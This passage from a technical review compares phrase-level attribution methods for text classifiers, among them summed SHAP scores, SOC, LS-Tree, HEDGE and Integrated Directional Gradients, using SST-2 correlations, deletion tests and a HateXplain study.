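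In three Yelp reviews containing "while", the ratio for BERT was 2.17 where the word meant "whereas" and below 0.1 where it referred to time. Three reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but a method that found no real interactions would be unlikely to separate the two meanings so sharply.

LS-Tree needs very few model runs. A 20-word sentence with a binary tree has 39 constituents, so it takes 39 runs plus one on the blank text. But LS-Tree runs the model on each phrase without the rest of the sentence, so it can miss interactions that appear only in context. In "no less funny", the values of "no", "less" and "no less" are all 0 when "funny" is hidden, so LS-Tree finds no interaction at the node "no less". When "funny" is visible, adding either word alone turns the output negative and adding both restores it, a joint effect of 12. The Shapley interaction index averages the two contexts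 and gives 6.

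## What have experiments found about summed phrase scores?

There is little direct evidence. Mosca and colleagues compared Additive KernelSHAP with two other methods, but only by looking at examples. The closest quantitative test used GradSHAP, a gradient-based method related to KernelSHAP. A 2025 master's thesis ran deletion tests on phrases, but only for a method other than Additive KernelSHAP or GradSHAP. All these experiments used LSTMs or BERT-type classifiers, so they don't show how phrase sums behave on current large language models.

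### The GrammarSHAP examples

Mosca and colleagues show explanations of two negative predictions, which DistilBERT made with 79.5% and 81.8% confidence. They picked text that mixes positive and negative sentences, so a good explanation should show contributions in both directions. GrammarSHAP did this at level 5 of the tree. PartitionSHAP grouped the words too coarsely to show differences within a sentence. According to the paper, additive KernelSHAP missed the contributions that went against the overall sentiment.

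This would be a serious fault in practice, because mixed reviews are often the ones people want explained. But two examples, chosen by the developers of one of the methods, can't show how often it happens. Mosca and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is qualitative and name quantitative evaluation as their first priority for future work.

### Is the summing to blame?

The same paper contains a clue that something other than summing causes the fault. Mosca and colleagues' own grouped method hides each phrase as a unit and does not sum scores. They tried it with background data before switching to mask tokens, and one of the three problems they list with that version is that it highlighted only groups with the same sentiment as the whole text.

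| How the phrase gets its score | Background data | Mask tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word scores | misses opposite contributions | no result |
| Phrase hidden as a unit | misses opposite contributions | finds both directions |

The table lists Additive KernelSHAP as using background data, an assumption based on its running time. If that is right, both versions that use background data have the fault, and the only version that uses mask tokens doesn't. This suggests that the fault comes from how words are hidden, though the missing result leaves some doubt.

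Filling the gap would require no extra classifier runs, because GrammarSHAP's level 0 already provides KernelSHAP word scores computed with mask tokens, and these only need to be summed along the tree.

In principle, summing can show opposite contributions. In the running example "not really funny", the full text has a value of −3, but "really funny" has a sum of +2. A sum hides an opposing word only when the other words in the phrase outweigh it. The word scores would help to locate the fault. If some words at level 0 oppose the prediction but no phrase at level 5 does, the addition has cancelled them out. If no word opposes it, the fault arose before the addition.

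KernelSHAP scores each word relative to the background words that replace it, so the choice of background data could produce one-sided scores. Suppose the words don't interact, a mildly positive phrase adds 1 to the log-odds of a positive review, and the replacement words add 1.5 on average because they come from enthusiastic reviews. The phrase then gets a score of −0.5. Whether this happened depends on the background texts, which the paper doesn't describe.

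Another possible cause is the SHAP library's default setting at the time, which could drop weak words from the explanation. In a mostly negative review, the few positive words may well be among them.

### Comparing phrase scores with human ratings

Jin and colleagues tested phrase scores on SST-2, whose sentences come with constituency trees and a human sentiment rating for every phrase. They trained a BERT classifier (about 92% accuracy) and an LSTM (about 82%) on whole sentences, without the phrase ratings. They then scored each phrase with several methods and calculated the correlation between those scores and the ratings.

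Their own main method is Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which estimates the average effect of a phrase across different contexts:

1. Remove the words around the phrase, up to a distance of ten words.
2. Fill the gap with words from a language model trained on the same reviews.
3. Run the classifier on the new text, once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place.
4. Repeat with 20 different fillings and average the differences between the two outputs.

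SOC runs the classifier 40 times for each phrase. A 20-word sentence with a binary tree has 39 constituents, so SOC needs at most 1,560 runs, compared with KernelSHAP's default of 2,088. SOC also has to run the language model.

The results below include SCD, a second method from the same paper that applies the same averaging inside the network, layer by layer. Contextual decomposition and its agglomerative form are older methods that split a network's internal values into a part due to the phrase and a part due to the rest. Occlusion hides the phrase in its original sentence, and direct feed gives the model only the phrase.

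| Method | Phrases, BERT | Phrases, LSTM | Words, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 | 0.627 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.548 |
| GradSHAP | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.507 |
| Direct feed | 0.489 | 0.559 | 0.201 |
| Occlusion | 0.408 | 0.490 | 0.223 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.370 | 0.186 | 0.305 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.307 | 0.473 | 0.233 |

SOC matched the ratings better than GradSHAP on both models. On BERT, SOC's scores account for about 44% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 36% for GradSHAP's. On the LSTM, the figures are 32% and 29%.

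GradSHAP did well for a method based on word scores, though. On BERT it beat direct feed, occlusion and both forms of contextual decomposition, all of which can give a phrase a score that differs from the sum of its word scores. It also scored about the same as SCD, which Jin and colleagues designed to meet both of their requirements for phrase scores. Allowing phrase scores to differ from the sum is evidently not enough to make them match human ratings.

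The last column suggests that GradSHAP's disadvantage comes partly from its scores for single words. It trails SOC by 0.12 on single words, where nothing is summed, and by only 0.06 on phrases. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the word test uses the coefficients of a linear classifier instead of human ratings. Still, better word scores might narrow the phrase gap without any change to the summing.

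### How close is GradSHAP to summed KernelSHAP?

GradSHAP combines SHAP with integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes the input from a blank baseline to the real text and tracks how the output responds to each part. KernelSHAP doesn't use gradients, and the two methods can give the same word quite different scores, so 0.599 is not a result for KernelSHAP.

The 0.599 figure may not be a result for sums either. Jin and colleagues describe SHAP as an additive method that scores individual words, which suggests that they added up the word scores, but they don't explain how they scored phrases with it. The code published with the paper, INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), doesn't show how they did it, because it has modules for contextual decomposition, SCD and SOC but none for GradSHAP.

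The choice to sum word scores matters because sums tend to grow with the length of a phrase, while human ratings stay on a fixed scale. Averaging the scores would stop a long positive phrase from scoring higher than a short one merely because it has more words, and it could raise or lower the correlation with human ratings.

### What agreement with people measures

Human ratings measure how positive a phrase sounds to people, while an explanation is supposed to show how the model uses the phrase. The two can differ because the model is wrong or because the phrase plays an unusual role in a sentence.

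A phrase in SST-2 has the same rating wherever it appears, which favours methods like SOC that average over contexts. The sum for "really funny" falls from 7 to 2 when "not" comes before it, but a person would probably rate the phrase very positive in both cases. The lower sum counts as an error in this test, even though it correctly includes the phrase's share of the interactions with "not".

In a second analysis, Jin and colleagues averaged each phrase's scores over all 2,210 test sentences. The correlations on BERT rose only slightly, to 0.671 for SOC and 0.608 for GradSHAP, and the gap stayed the same. Context could still be the reason for SOC's lead, because most long phrases probably occur only once in the test set, and averaging can't remove the influence of context from a single sentence.

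Another experiment in the paper shows more directly that higher agreement with people doesn't always mean higher faithfulness to the model. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual reviews plus single words with reversed labels, so that "good" by itself counted as negative. This LSTM was as accurate on full sentences as the original LSTM. But direct feed's correlation with the phrase ratings fell from 0.559 to 0.09, and its correlation with the word ratings from 0.680 to −0.38. SOC's correlations stayed above 0.55 for phrases and 0.60 for words.

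Direct feed accurately measured how the altered model responds to a single word, and its scores differed from people's judgments because those responses did. Jin and colleagues present this difference as a weakness of direct feed, and it is one for a reader who wants to understand predictions on full reviews.

Shapley values should be less sensitive to this kind of manipulation, because the model's output for a word shown alone has a weight of only 1/n in that word's Shapley value, where n is the number of words. In a 20-word sentence, changing that output from +1 to −1 lowers the word's score by 0.1, provided the model behaves normally when more words are visible.

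### Which explanations people preferred

Jin and colleagues also showed people BERT's predictions on SST-2 with phrase scores from SOC, SCD, GradSHAP and agglomerative contextual decomposition, drawn on each sentence's tree. The participants ranked the four explanations by how much they made them trust the model. SOC ranked significantly higher than GradSHAP (p < 0.001) and agglomerative contextual decomposition (p < 0.05).

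GradSHAP's phrase scores correlate far better with human ratings than those of agglomerative contextual decomposition (0.599 against 0.370). Yet in the rankings, SOC's lead over GradSHAP was statistically clearer than its lead over agglomerative contextual decomposition. People may have disliked something about GradSHAP that the correlation doesn't capture. One possibility may be how it handles contrast. In the paper's example of a negative sentence with two parts joined by "but", SOC and SCD showed the contrast between the parts, while GradSHAP and contextual decomposition didn't. This resembles the complaint about Additive KernelSHAP, though the cause here need not involve background reviews like those KernelSHAP uses.

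Trust is also a questionable goal for an explanation, because a tree that makes a bad model look sensible would rank well.

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE, their interaction-based method, on LSTM, CNN and BERT classifiers with SST and IMDb reviews. They used automatic and human tests, and report that its explanations were more faithful and understandable than those of competing methods. HEDGE finds its own phrases by splitting a text where the interactions are weakest, so we can't infer from these results how summing performs on a fixed parse tree.

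### Deletion tests for phrases

A deletion test checks an explanation against the model without human ratings. It hides the highest-scoring parts and measures how far the output for the predicted class falls. A large fall, called high comprehensiveness, means the prediction depended on those parts. The opposite test keeps only the highest-scoring parts, and a small fall means they were sufficient for the prediction.

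These tests usually rank single words. Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, extends them to the levels of a parse tree:

1. Stretch the short branches of the tree so that every level covers the whole text.
2. At each level, divide the scores by the sum of their absolute values.
3. Choose a threshold between 0 and 1, hide every phrase that scores at least that much, and record the fall in the predicted class's probability.
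4. Repeat for all thresholds and calculate the area under the resulting curve. Do the same for the test that keeps only the high-scoring phrases, and subtract that area from 1 so that higher is better in both tests.
5. Average the curves over the levels, then calculate the overall areas.

In the running example, the model's output is negative, so scores towards the predicted class have the opposite sign. At level 1 the sums become 5 for "not" and −2 for "really funny", or 0.71 and −0.29 after step 2. For any threshold up to 0.71, the test hides "not". Only "really funny" remains, and the output for the negative class falls by 10, from 3 to −7. Above 0.71 the test hides nothing. The area is therefore about 7.1. (It exceeds 1 because the example uses raw scores instead of probabilities.)

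With unit scores, "not" gets 5.5 and "really funny" gets −2.5. The test hides the same word with the same effect, but it now stops at a threshold of 0.69, so the area is about 6.9. The sum does better only because it gives "not" a larger share of the total. That share has little to do with how well either score describes the phrase.

A deletion test can therefore distinguish sums from unit scores only on texts where the two rank the phrases differently. A stricter test would compare each score with the actual effect of hiding its phrase. Both scores would fail that test here, because they are positive for "really funny" but hiding the phrase raises the output.

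Long phrases cause another problem, because hiding ten words usually changes the output more than hiding two, regardless of the method used to choose them. The root is a single unit that covers the whole text. If it supports the prediction, its score is 1, so the test hides all the text at every threshold and gives every method the same result.

To reduce this bias, Ballestero Ribó gives each level the weight

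number of texts that reach the level / average share of the text covered by the level's longest phrase.

High levels of the parse tree contribute less because fewer texts reach them and their phrases cover more words. The root still contributes, so the result for phrases isn't directly comparable with the result for single words.

### A test on hate speech

Ballestero Ribó applied these tests to a BERT classifier that separates hateful posts from normal ones. The posts came from HateXplain, a Twitter and Gab dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that made a post hateful. After dropping posts that were merely offensive or on which all three annotators disagreed, he had 13,749 left. The classifier was right on 90.3% of the test posts.

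He compared integrated gradients, SHAP's Partition Explainer (PartitionSHAP), and Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG), which scores phrases as well as words. He measured agreement with people by the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is high when the highest-scoring words are mostly words that at least one annotator highlighted and few highlighted words get low scores.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
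|---|---|---|---|
| IDG, words | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| SHAP, words | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, words | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| IDG, phrases | – | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Higher is better in every column. For single words, IDG agreed best with the annotators but did worst in both deletion tests, where SHAP came first. Anyone choosing by human judgement would have picked the method least faithful to this model. The differences are small and come from one classifier, so the order of the three methods is less certain than the general lesson that the method people agree with most may not be the most faithful.

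The thesis gives no phrase-level results for SHAP. Adding up its SHAP word scores along the same trees and running the same test would provide the missing evidence on summed scores. KernelSHAP's word scores could still behave differently, because PartitionSHAP's are Owen-type values from a binary tree.

IDG's comprehensiveness rises from 0.08 for words to 0.13 for phrases. According to the abstract, the phrase results suggest that IDG can account for dependencies that traditional methods overlook. But phrase length alone raises comprehensiveness, and the weights only partly correct for this.

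### Does IDG measure interactions?

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021) introduced the method in *Integrated Directional Gradients* (IDG). IDG moves the input in a straight line from a blank baseline to the real text and measures how fast the output changes in the direction of each phrase. A phrase's "dividend" is the absolute value of its average rate, scaled so that the dividends of all constituents sum to 1. Harsanyi dividends inspired the name, but the quantity is different. A phrase's score is its own dividend plus those of all the smaller units inside it, down to the individual numbers in each token's vector.

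Their example is the negative review "Frenetic but not really funny.", with an XLNet classifier:

| Phrase | Sum of its parts' scores | IDG score |
|---|---|---|
| Frenetic but | 0.269 + 0.137 = 0.406 | 0.407 |
| really funny | 0.099 + 0.189 = 0.288 | 0.289 |
| not really funny | 0.165 + 0.289 = 0.454 | 0.454 |

The scores are sums to within 0.001, although the purpose of IDG is to capture interactions. The definition explains why. For a set S of input numbers, it simplifies to

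IDG(S) = Σ IG(i) / ‖z(S)‖,

where IG(i) is the integrated gradient of number i, the sum runs over all numbers in S, and ‖z(S)‖ is the distance between S's values in the text and in the baseline. Apart from this distance, the phrase's dividend contains nothing but a sum of integrated gradients. It is also a single term, while each token in the example contributes 768 terms of its own, one for each number in its vector.

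Two models with the same integrated gradients therefore get the same IDG tree, even if words interact differently in each model. Trees of summed Shapley values have the same limitation. Sikdar and colleagues report that IDG captures negation and conjunction, but its formula doesn't measure interaction separately. Their axioms also require a phrase to score at least as high as its parts combined, so the score can't show that two words are redundant.

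The sign can still change from one level of the parse tree to the next. In one racist post from the thesis, IDG marks "cutie" as evidence for hate speech but "is so cutie" as evidence against it. Ballestero Ribó interprets this as showing interactions between phrases. But under the formula, a phrase has the same sign as the total of its words' scores, so the sign can change without any interaction if "is" and "so" outweigh "cutie".

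This makes the thesis more relevant to summing. If IDG's scores were as close to sums on BERT as they are in the XLNet example, the results for phrases are effectively a deletion test of summed scores. However, those sums are of absolute gradients, which can't cancel each other as positive and negative Shapley values can.

### Do interactions follow the parse tree?

A parse tree is most useful for explaining a model if the model's interactions mostly stay within constituents. Jin and colleagues provide indirect evidence that interactions are at least local. As SOC replaced more of the words around a phrase, its scores' agreement with human ratings first improved and then levelled off. Jin and colleagues take this as support for the idea that words rarely interact with distant ones.

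Neighbouring words often share a small constituent, so a model that responded only to distance would also seem to follow the parse tree. A fair test would compare pairs of words that are the same distance apart. In "The time for action is now.", "for action" is a constituent, while "action is" crosses the boundary between the subject and the verb phrase. If the model follows syntax, pairs like the first should tend to interact more strongly than pairs like the second across many sentences.

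LS-Tree found that BERT showed stronger interactions than average where "but" joins its neighbours, which fits the idea that models respond to grammatical structure. However, "but" signals a contrast wherever it stands, and LS-Tree tested only constituents, so it couldn't compare them with other groups of words. The pair "never fails" in the SPEX example shows that a strong interaction can also cross a constituent boundary.

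By default, INK Lab's code for SOC replaces the words nearest to a phrase. For LSTMs, it can instead replace the rest of the constituent directly above the phrase, which offers another way to test whether interactions follow syntax. If they do, replacing those words should remove more of the context's influence than replacing the same number of nearby words from outside that constituent.
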